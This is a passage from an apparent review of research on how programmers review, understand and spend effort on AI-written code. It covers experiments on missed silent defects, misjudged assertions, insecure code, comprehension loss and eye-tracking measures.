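| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
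| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The hardest defect to find was a one-character error. The code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. Only one reviewer in twelve objected, perhaps because merging time slots that touch is often correct.

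The share of silent defects that programmers caught depends on which six were chosen. It could have been anywhere from almost zero, if all six were like the class times, to three-quarters, if all were like the refund error. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people miss defects but poor evidence about how often they miss them at work. Dissanayake and colleagues also warn that the tasks were short, that they planted the defects, and that real projects are larger and less certain. One participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

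Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed its silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone to repairing and retesting the code after they found the defect, so the difference alone doesn't show that reviewers should slow down. The refund task, which had the highest catch rate, also had the shortest average time. More time probably helps reviewers who use it to think of a good test, but rerunning the same example would not help.

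Python skill made a clearer difference. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the argument that good reviewing depends on programming skill, although participants rated their own proficiency and only seven were in the advanced group. The 57.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of what experts can do, especially on systems they have worked on for years.

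### Why the second round went better

Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. If reviewers simply became less alert as a session went on, they should have resolved a smaller share in the second round. Silent-defect tasks took six to ten minutes on average, so six tasks probably lasted long enough for a decline like the one in Mackworth's clock test to appear.

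The rise doesn't prove that alertness held up, because participants had also practised and seen their results from the first round. One participant had failed a task that seemed fine, suspected a trap, and checked more carefully from then on. Alertness could still have fallen, but by too little to cancel out these gains. To measure any such loss, the experimenters would have needed a second group that received no results between rounds.

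Still, the details suggest that participants did not stop paying attention. They went beyond the compulsory check in 92% of first-round cases and 91% of second-round cases. The share of cases with a targeted check rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. The evidence for better targeting is weaker, because the rise in targeted checks was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, while the rises in recognition and resolution were significant.

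Participants may also have become more suspicious in general. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective, so after the first round people had good reason to expect more defects. In signal detection terms, they may have lowered their criterion without getting better at telling good code from bad. Counting how often they "corrected" code that was already right would test this, but the paper doesn't include that number.

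The high defect rate also limits how far the experiment's results apply to everyday reviewing. A programmer whose agent fails silently once in fifty changes gets few reminders that it can fail, and no one scores their reviews after every third pull request. The experiment did not test the prediction that reviewers catch a smaller share of defects when defects are rare.

### After a visible failure

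A visible failure might reduce reviewers' automation complacency. When the silent defect came immediately after the visibly broken task, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's scrutiny and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

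They call the result suggestive, because only six people were in the group with a task in between. That group's low rate is another reason for doubt. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved it 39% of the time. If a warning wears off, people should return to about that rate, but the six resolved only 9%. Either a correct task after a failure makes reviewers much less careful than they were to begin with, which would be surprising, or much of the gap is chance.

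Across all cases, the visible failure made no difference. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before it and, according to the paper, 40% of those that came after. The 12 and the 1 add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so the paper's counts seem to be missing one case. An agent's occasional visible failures might keep reviewers alert, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

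### Judging a test instead of the code

Since reading AI-written code is slow, some researchers propose that programmers review something shorter, such as an assertion. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. For a sorting function, the condition might be that the output is in order. Reviewing assertions instead of code saves work only if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

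In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and a model-written assertion about its output. Half the assertions were wrong. Participants had to say whether each assertion was correct, and could assume that the function itself was.

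Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both types of assertion, and it was no lower when they were mistaken. The silent-defect experiment had similar results with a different task, so the overconfidence is less likely to be due to one unusual set of problems.

The worst result involved a function that had to return the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion computed the expected answer from the first list without removing repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

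Participants could tell right assertions from wrong ones to some extent, even though they scored only 49% on the wrong ones. They called 74% of the right assertions correct, compared with 51% of the wrong ones. Pooling everyone's answers gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.6, which is weak. With the same sensitivity but no bias towards answering "correct", they would have scored about 62% on both kinds. Their poor record on wrong assertions therefore came partly from limited ability and partly from a bias towards accepting them.

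Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether explanations in plain English help, by giving some assertions an accurate comment, some a flawed one and some none. Comments brought no measurable improvement overall, even when they were accurate. People who read an accurate comment took about 20 seconds longer than those who had none.

Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were the most troublesome. Participants who read them were right 54% of the time, against 63% with no comment. That difference could be chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with accurate comments. Incomplete comments also raised confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. An agent's summary of its own changes is usually incomplete too, so it might have the same effect on someone reading a diff, though this experiment didn't test such summaries.

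Ten more programmers then worked through five functions each while thinking aloud. The most dependable approach was to compare the assertion with the description clause by clause, which works when something is plainly missing but less well when every clause is present and one is subtly wrong. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong judgements.

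When these programmers rejected an assertion, they often constructed a counterexample. In 14 of the 18 cases, they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. Some of the participants who tested a refund may likewise have done so because they had already noticed something odd in the code. If so, telling reviewers to write targeted tests would help less than one would expect from the 65% success rate, because reviewers would first have to notice something odd.

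Experience did not predict accuracy on the assertions, although skilled programmers were better at finding silent defects. This may be because finding and repairing a defect involves more programming than answering yes or no, or because the evidence for the skilled programmers' advantage comes from very few people. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make fewer or different mistakes. People's difficulty with the logic of a faulty assertion is less likely to have changed.

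### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Worries about overconfidence go back to *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment in which 47 people wrote short security-related programs, such as one that encrypts a message. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant produced insecure solutions more often than the other 14 in four of the five tasks that counted, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure.

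Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and the model is long out of date. More importantly, the experiment compared people who had an assistant with people who wrote the code themselves, so it can't separate the effect of insecure suggestions from the effect of careless reviewing.

Other experiments have not consistently found that assistants make code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 58 students in which critical security bugs rose by less than 10%, and another with 25 people in which the assistant improved security only on complex problems. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers each did one security task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. Copilot helped them write working code but made no significant difference to whether they used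 the security features safely.

The finding about confidence has held up better. Many of the 44 developers did not realise that their finished code was insecure, even though the experimenters had told them security would count. Only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. The result doesn't show that Copilot caused the misjudgement, since developers also misjudge security in code they write by hand.

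Newer tools still produce working code that is insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, reports that in one benchmark, attacks succeeded against about half of the AI-written programs that worked correctly. In another, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. These security holes are silent defects, and a reviewer who only tries out the feature will not see them.

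### The missing comparison with human-written code

None of these experiments shows that AI-written code is harder to review than a colleague's. No published experiment appears to have given reviewers AI-written and human-written code of equal quality and counted the defects they found, which is what it would take to show this. Several experiments have varied what reviewers believe about who or what wrote the code, which answers part of the question.

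The largest experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), gave 447 engineers at Microsoft the same four pieces of code, with a note saying either that the author had used AI or that they hadn't. The note made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. Saying that the author was a junior engineer did lower the ratings, so the method could detect a bias.

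Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the published results don't include how many the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments on buggy code, and partway through the study the experimenters began requiring at least one comment. The note described a person using AI as a tool, so the results may not apply to code that an agent wrote on its own.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, came closer to the ideal design. They had 32 software practitioners review code that people had written before AI assistants were available. The researchers added faults to the code and falsely labelled some passages as generated by a model, so the labels could not be related to the code's real quality. But they were studying where people look, and they chose not to measure whether anyone found the faults.

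*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on performance. The researchers asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and repair errors in code from Copilot, and told only half of them where it came from. The informed group did better and reported a higher workload, which goes against the idea that people relax when they know a machine wrote the code. But all the code came from Copilot, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have handled errors in code written by humans. Only eight of the 28 had used Copilot before, and people who use such tools all day may react differently.

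Making the two kinds of code equal is hard because people and models make different mistakes. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, analysed more than 500,000 samples and found that AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive, with more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while human-written code had a more complex structure and more problems that make software hard to maintain. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also found different patterns of defects in Python code from people and from models. Both studies counted problems across large collections of code, and the second relied on automatic tools that flag poor structure as well as bugs, so neither measured how hard the defects are for a reviewer to spot.

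Planting the same kinds of defect in both sets of code, as in the experiment outlined earlier, would avoid this problem. But it would also remove the models' characteristic mistakes, which may be the main reason their code is hard to review. Leaving the natural mistakes in would keep the task realistic, but the defects being compared would then differ in difficulty. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across six small planted defects, so differences in difficulty could easily hide any effect of who wrote the code.

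## Experiments on how well people understand code a model wrote

People who get code from a model usually know less about it than people who write it themselves. Several experiments suggest this, though mostly with students, small tasks and tests taken within the hour. There is much less evidence for the common complaint that AI-written code is harder to read.

Programmers often merge three claims about code written by models. The first is that it is hard to follow. The second is that people read it less carefully than other code. The third is that people understand code less when they didn't write it, no matter who or what did. The difference affects what would help. Better models could write more readable code, and teams could set aside more time for review if people are skimming. But neither would help much if understanding comes from writing the code.

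### What a comprehension test measures

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they set a task that ought to require one. The earlier payment function, which retries after a timeout and can charge a customer twice, shows how much depends on the task they choose:

| Measure | A question about the payment function | How to answer it and still miss the double charge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting output | What does it return if the first request times out and the second succeeds? | Trace the lines, which all do what they appear to do |
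| Summarising | What is it for? | Read its name |
| Locating structure | Which line sets the delay? | Search for "sleep" |
| Modifying code | Allow five attempts instead of three | Change one number |
| Explaining a design choice | Why is it safe to send the request again? | Difficult, because it isn't safe |

The question about the design choice is the most revealing, but people can work out from it where to look, and researchers have to mark the answers by hand. People can also invent a good reason for a choice they never consciously made.

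*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that participants may use shortcuts to complete a task without understanding the code. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), the researchers kept the code on screen during the questions to avoid testing recall. Some of the experiments below hid the code, which probably understates how well reviewers understand it, since they have the diff in front of them when they review. However, a programmer discussing a failure in a meeting does have to rely on memory.

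Asking people how well they understand code is easy, but their answers can differ from what they actually know. *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025) added factual questions for this reason after its first week of data collection.

### Is AI-written code harder to read?

Atlassian (2025), which sells software to development teams, compared human-written code with code from its own agent, RovoDev, which ran on GPT-4. The comparison covered 144 real work items and 250 files in six programming languages. Atlassian scored the code with formulas based on factors such as the number of lines, the share of comments, and cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through the code). The differences were negligible in Java, Kotlin, Go and Scala. In TypeScript and Python, the agent's code was slightly longer and slightly less maintainable.

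Atlassian was testing its own product, and no human read the code for these scores. The formulas also don't measure whether code makes sense, so the payment function would score about the same with or without the bug. Still, if AI-written code were convoluted, measures like these should have detected some of that. In Atlassian's survey of 118 practitioners, 39% thought AI-written code was more readable than human code and 34% thought it was about the same.

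Opinions on this aren't very reliable either. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) interviewed programmers after an experiment. One said that human-written code was usually easier to understand, and cited code from the experiment that had been easier than their own AI-generated solution, but a model had written that code too.

Beginners struggle with AI-written code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students from introductory programming courses five problems each. For each problem, the students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read a function written by Code Llama, a model released in 2023, and predicted what that code would actually return. The researchers chose a mix of correct and faulty functions. The students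 succeeded on only 32.5% of the 160 task instances.

One problem was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. A faulty version reversed each word again after sorting. Given "ab" and "ca", a correct function returns "ac" and "ba", but the faulty one returns "ca" and "ab". A student who assumes the code matches its description will predict the wrong output. Zi and colleagues identified this automation bias as one barrier, along with unfamiliar Python syntax and the extra difficulty for students whose first language wasn't English.

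The 32.5% figure is almost no guide to how professionals would do, since they would read these short functions easily and know the syntax. Automation bias is the barrier most likely to affect them too, because experts show it with other kinds of automation. The experiment also had no human-written functions for comparison. Beginners might have done just as badly with textbook code, so the result doesn't show that the model's style was the problem.

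### Writing code or asking for it

Oertel and colleagues tested the effect of authorship more directly. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each got three small Java problems, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one by hand and another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. For the third, they only read the description.

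The experimenters then planted errors in each participant's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the remaining problem. Participants, who had not expected this, had to find the errors by reading the code.

| | Own code | Code produced with the model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
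| Finds that participants credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |

Participants did modestly better with their own code than with the model's, by 8.5 percentage points and about nine seconds per error. The time difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The gap between the model's code and unseen code was much larger.

People who had asked a model for code and worked with the result knew it far better than code they had never seen. This larger gap is relevant to ordinary code review, where the reviewer also had no part in producing a colleague's change. It supports the sceptic's point that requesting a change gives the reviewer a head start in understanding it.

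The head start may depend on how much work the model leaves to the person. When the researchers gave the model only the task description, it failed one of the three problems on all ten attempts. Participants spent an average of 14.5 minutes on the problem they solved with the model, including some time correcting it. In an exploratory analysis, participants who copied more of the task description into their requests and kept more of the model's code took longer to find the errors. A programmer who gives a good agent a one-sentence request and gets back a finished diff may know little more about it than someone who wasn't involved.

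The method also favours authors, because they can notice that an experimenter has changed a line of their code. Real defects aren't introduced that way. If an author misunderstood timeouts when writing the payment function, the faulty code would match their memory of it. The experiment shows that authors know their own code better, but this might not make them better at finding their own mistakes.

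The Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises an experiment with 69 participants, from bachelor's students to working professionals. Each did one coding task with AI tools and another without, then answered questions about the code they had just produced, without AI or internet access. The article reports that median task completeness was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it, and that the median share of questions answered correctly was 87.5% for code written with AI and 100% for code written without it.

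In the statistical model, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.58. A 90% chance of answering correctly would fall to about 84%, and a 70% chance would fall to about 57%.

The loss of understanding was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why someone had implemented something in a particular way, and not for questions about where the code did something. Writing a set of automated tests from scratch showed both the biggest productivity gain and the largest loss of understanding. With AI, median completeness on that task rose from 42.5 to 100, while the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 67%.

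Part of the loss may come from people with AI having more code to explain. People without AI had typically finished about a third of the task, possibly the easiest third, and answered questions about what they had produced. A fairer comparison would ask both groups about the same completed parts. For a team, though, the extra code is part of the problem because someone will have to maintain all of it.

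*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to the way people review an agent's work. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. One group used a GPT-4.1 agent that edited their files, showed its edits as diffs and summarised what it had done. The other group had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and was limited to generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

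The agent group finished faster and produced more accurate websites, but then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, which was hidden except for snippets in the questions. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is conventionally a large effect. Access to diffs and summaries did not make up for writing less code.

The agent group did worse on three of the four kinds of question. The exception was questions about how the website would behave if a given snippet changed. A mental model is mainly used to predict the effects of changes, so much of the agent group's lower performance may have come from remembering less of what the code contained. But each student got at most three questions about changes, too few to rule out a real difference between the groups.

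Students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started with better websites. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the initial website, the students who had used the agent did worse. This result is weaker evidence than the quiz, because students who built an accurate website with the limited chatbot were probably better programmers than those who needed an agent to do it. A short background test can only partly correct for that difference.

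*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also reports higher performance and lower retention with AI, among 55 mostly novice C programmers.

### Passing the tests without understanding the code

All of these tasks were small or started with almost no code, whereas most programming means changing an existing system. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students 3,818 lines of code from a sports analytics website they had never seen. The students added one feature without GitHub Copilot and then a similar feature with it. They had 30 minutes for each feature, and after each one they took a 15-point test about the existing code.

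| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Time on the first part of the feature | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Comprehension score | 52% | 48% |

Performance improved a lot, while the small fall in comprehension could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Copilot may still have harmed comprehension, because everyone used it second, after spending half an hour in the same code, and their scores should have gone up. Either Copilot cancelled out the benefit of that practice, or 15 people were too few to detect an improvement.

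The students whose performance improved most with Copilot did not show larger gains in comprehension. Passing the tests did not show that a student understood the code. One student passed all 13 but scored only 5 points for comprehension, and described the work as copying and pasting Copilot's first solution.

Qiao and colleagues also categorized what the students did on screen. The eight with the highest comprehension scores switched from writing code to inspecting it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring ones. The students who understood less therefore spent more of their time looking at the suggestions, but checked the code less within the program itself.

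We can't tell whether inspecting the code improved the students' understanding, or whether students who already understood it found it easier to inspect. Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference in how often people checked their own code and the model's. Of 35 participants, 25 ran the tests on their own code and 27 on the model's, but ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially. Recordings of people running tests don't show whether they read the model's code less carefully, so researchers have turned to eye tracking.

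### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to work on two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without help from AI.

People with the assistant scored about 50% on average, compared with about 67% for people without it. The paper reports this gap as 17%, but the unit should be percentage points, since a 17% fall from 67% would give about 56%. The raw difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Using the assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average.

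Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior. But according to the paper, more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI did better at every level of experience. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a beginners' problem, although all the participants were new to Trio.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, while people with it ran into a median of one. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference. If so, people would get even less practice with an agent that fixes its own errors before anyone sees them.

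How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Style of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
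| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own style, so those who asked good questions may have been more interested in Trio. In the paper, people who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it, so any benefit of writing code doesn't seem to come from typing it.

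The quiz measured knowledge of the Trio library rather than understanding of a particular program. A reviewer could know Trio perfectly and still not know why a colleague had set a particular time limit. But a reviewer who has never learned how Trio handles errors will struggle with any program that uses it.

What each study can show depends on what it compared:

| Study | Comparison | Claim it tests |
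|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Formula scores for human-written and AI-written code | AI-written code is harder to read |
| Zi and colleagues | Different AI-written functions, all read by beginners | None of the three, without human-written code |
| Oertel and colleagues | Own code, code produced with a model, unseen code | People understand code less if they didn't write it |
| The 69-participant experiment | The same people with and without AI | People understand code less if they didn't write it |
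| Balepur and colleagues | An agent and a chatbot that left the writing to the user | People understand code less if they didn't write it |
| Qiao and colleagues | The same people with and without Copilot | Whether AI help changes understanding of the code around a change, with some evidence on how people read |
| Shen and Tamkin | People with and without an assistant | People learn less about a library when they get help using it |

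The authorship claim has the best support, but it isn't specific to AI, since it applies just as much to a colleague's code.

### Cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to taking on debt, because the team saves time now but has more work later. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a similar problem, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Others use "comprehension debt" for the gap between what a team knows and what it needs to know to maintain its code. Chou and colleagues also mention "epistemic debt", which emphasises whether developers can explain or repair programs they made with AI.

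Some researchers instead use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in a person's own skills or mental engagement. An excellent programmer who approves a hundred changes without studying them may be unable to explain the system even though their skills haven't declined.

Suppose a team replaces a share r of its code every month, and that somebody on the team comes to understand a share u of the new code. If nobody leaves or forgets anything, the share of the system that someone understands changes like this:

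next month's share = (1 − r) × this month's share + r × u

In a hypothetical example, a team starts out understanding 90% of its system, replaces 5% of the code each month and understands half of the new code. The share it understands would fall to 72% after a year and 62% after two. If agents doubled the replacement rate to 10% a month, the share would fall to 61% after one year. Faster replacement speeds up the decline but doesn't change the long-run level, which is 50% here because the team understands half of the new code.

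The team might not notice the debt for a long time, because the system keeps working and people tend to assume that somebody else knows how it works. They find out when a payment provider changes its rules and nobody can say which parts of the program depend on the old ones.

Using code without fully understanding it can be worthwhile. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people saved about ten minutes by using the model and later spent only half a minute longer looking for errors. They also missed more of the errors, and the resulting harm could far outweigh the time saved. But if nobody will ever need to change or repair the code, not understanding it creates no extra work later.

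There isn't much evidence beyond short experiments. Oertel and colleagues cite a review of writing by practitioners, who report that code is harder to maintain and debug and that knowledge in their teams is fragmented. They also cite an analysis of 621 student diaries that found students accepting code without understanding how it worked. These sources show that people recognise the problem, but they can't show how common it is or how much AI has added to it.

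Longer studies mostly concern skill. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues with 32 undergraduates learning React, a library for building web interfaces. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill, though weaker students may have relied on it more. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests that ban AI. Yao argues that those contests tend to admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it instead of practising. Neither study measured whether a team still understood its own system.

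Measuring how well teams understand their code wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could pick functions at random from code that a team merged three months earlier and ask the people responsible to predict what would break if a given line changed. Repeating this every few months, with teams that use agents to different degrees, would show whether understanding was falling. It would also show how much teams understood before agents arrived, which may well have been less than they think.

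### Asking the model to explain it later

Perhaps teams don't need to keep all this understanding, because they can ask a model to explain the code when a question comes up. Programmers already read only the code they need to, and no one understands every library they use. Unlike the documentation that Naur thought inadequate, a model can answer questions and search the whole program for features that resemble a new request.

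Asking questions about generated code does seem to help some people. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two participants who generated code and then asked questions about it had the highest average quiz score. But they asked while still working on the task, when they knew what they were trying to build. A programmer returning to the code after six months may not know that.

Access to a model isn't enough to make people understand code. The students in Qiao and colleagues' experiment could have asked Copilot to explain the website, but ten of the 15 said it hadn't helped them understand the code. Several had used it only to produce code. They had a time limit, as most programmers do, and nobody had told them to ask for explanations, so this shows what people do under pressure rather than what a model can teach them.

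A model can work out what code does by reading it and, if necessary, running it, but it can only guess why a decision was made if nobody recorded the reason. The clearest losses in the 69-participant experiment were on questions about these unrecorded reasons.

The bigger difficulty is knowing when to ask, so understanding code on demand is a much better plan for repairing it than for reviewing it. Once a customer complains about being charged twice, a programmer can give the complaint and the function to a model and will probably get a correct explanation within minutes. A reviewer has no complaint to start from, so to get the same explanation they have to ask what happens if the network loses the reply. Anyone who thinks of that question has already done most of the work of finding the bug.

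An experiment could test whether understanding code on demand is good enough by having programmers approve an agent's code, with half of them required to study it first. A month later, all of them would use the same model to help them fix a reported failure and review a new change that contains a silent defect. If understanding on demand is good enough, the two groups should do equally well at both tasks. If it works only when something prompts the right question, they should do about equally well at the repair, but those who had studied the code should catch the silent defect more often.

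## Eye tracking, reaction times and other measures of effort

Reviewing AI-written code may take more or less effort than programmers realise. Counting missed defects doesn't measure that effort, so researchers have also recorded where programmers look, how fast they react, and their brain, skin and heart activity. People look longer at code labelled as AI-generated, and they react more slowly when an assistant is available to explain code. When a model writes the code, few of these signals change, and those that do suggest less effort.

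### What the instruments record

An eye tracker follows a person's gaze across the screen. A rest on one point for more than 200 milliseconds is a fixation, and the jump between two fixations is a saccade. Researchers add up the fixations on a block of code to estimate how long someone spent processing it. They take short saccades as a sign of close reading and long ones as a sign of skimming.

The tactile detection-response task measures how much attention a person has to spare during another task. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they feel it. People respond more slowly when the main task is more demanding. Traffic researchers use the method to measure how much something distracts a driver. Because the signal is a touch, it doesn't compete with reading.

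Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As mental demand rises, theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) tend to strengthen at the front of the head, and alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second) tend to weaken further back. A higher ratio of theta to alpha therefore suggests a higher cognitive load (mental effort at that moment).

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure, RMSSD, is the root mean square of the differences between successive gaps. If three successive gaps last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and 60, and

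RMSSD = √((50² + 60²) / 2) ≈ 55 milliseconds

Effort and stress tend to make the gaps more even, which lowers the figure.

| Measure | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer total fixation time | More processing of that code | Confusion, or a bright highlight |
| Shorter saccades | Closer reading | Short lines of code |
| Slower response to the vibration | Less attention to spare | A hand busy typing |
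| Higher theta/alpha ratio | Higher cognitive load | Muscle and eye movements |
| Higher skin conductance | More arousal | Surprise, anxiety or a warm room |
| Lower heart-rate variability | More effort or stress | Movement or a change in breathing |
| Higher NASA-TLX score | More workload, as the person remembers it | Mood, or disappointment with the result |

NASA-TLX is the only questionnaire in the table. People fill it in after a task, rating the task's mental, physical and time demands and their own performance, effort and frustration.

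None of these measures shows whether effort is useful. A reviewer's load may rise because they are thinking hard about a risky line or struggling with a badly designed tool.

### Looking longer at labelled code

In the experiment with false AI labels on human-written code, Khojah and colleagues gave each of the 32 practitioners four Python files of about 77 lines to review, with up to ten minutes per file. The practitioners averaged seven years in the industry. The label above a passage named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave a date and the prompt that supposedly produced the code. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without.

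Participants looked at labelled code about 39% longer, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75% (a coefficient of 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, interval 0.09 to 0.56). The effect varied a lot between passages. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that people otherwise looked at for 15 seconds, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to a 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages.

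Suspicion of AI probably explains some of this. A game developer said that when a person has written strangely complex code, there is probably a reason for it, since they went to the trouble of writing it, but the same complexity from an AI just looked strange. This makes sense, because a model can generate complicated code with almost no effort.

But the label saying where the code came from also came with a coloured highlight, which would attract attention even without the words, and a prompt, which reviewers could compare with the code. A better control would have been a highlighted note saying that a colleague had written the code to meet the same request.

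The extra looking time may also depend on the lack of tests. Khojah and colleagues report that Bertram and colleagues (2020) found reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the experimenters presented a patch as automated. Participants in the study by Khojah and colleagues had no tests to look at. One engineer told them he or she would glance at the code for anything absurd and otherwise rely on the tests. In a real project with a passing test suite, an AI label might lead that engineer to spend less time on the code and so be more likely to miss a defect that the tests don't catch.

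Tang and colleagues ran an experiment with code that GitHub Copilot had actually generated. Participants often didn't recognise its origin unless the experimenters told them. Tang and colleagues report that those who knew searched the code more, moved their gaze between code and comments more often, and relied more on Copilot while making repairs.

### Whether scan length measures thoroughness

In the experiment with false labels, the length of people's saccades (the jumps their eyes make between fixations) did not change. The coefficient was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so a change of much more than 10% in either direction is unlikely. The average saccade was 85 to 110 pixels, or about four or five words. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly, even though many said they had.

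This conclusion relies too heavily on scan length, a measure from research on reading, where it helps to distinguish reading from skimming. If a reviewer's eyes start making much longer jumps, the reviewer is probably skipping things. But the review may have become more thorough even if the jumps stay the same length, because rereading can add looking time without changing scan length. Someone who reads a function three times at the same pace has the same average jump as someone who reads it once, but three times the fixation time.

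Scan length also doesn't measure most of the thinking. To find the double charge in the earlier payment function, a reviewer has to stop at the line that catches the timeout and consider what a timeout might mean. An eye tracker would record a long fixation there, or possibly at the edge of the screen. Careful reviewers also make long jumps, such as from a function call to its definition. Khojah and colleagues measured jumps only within each passage, so their figure leaves out jumps to other parts of the file.

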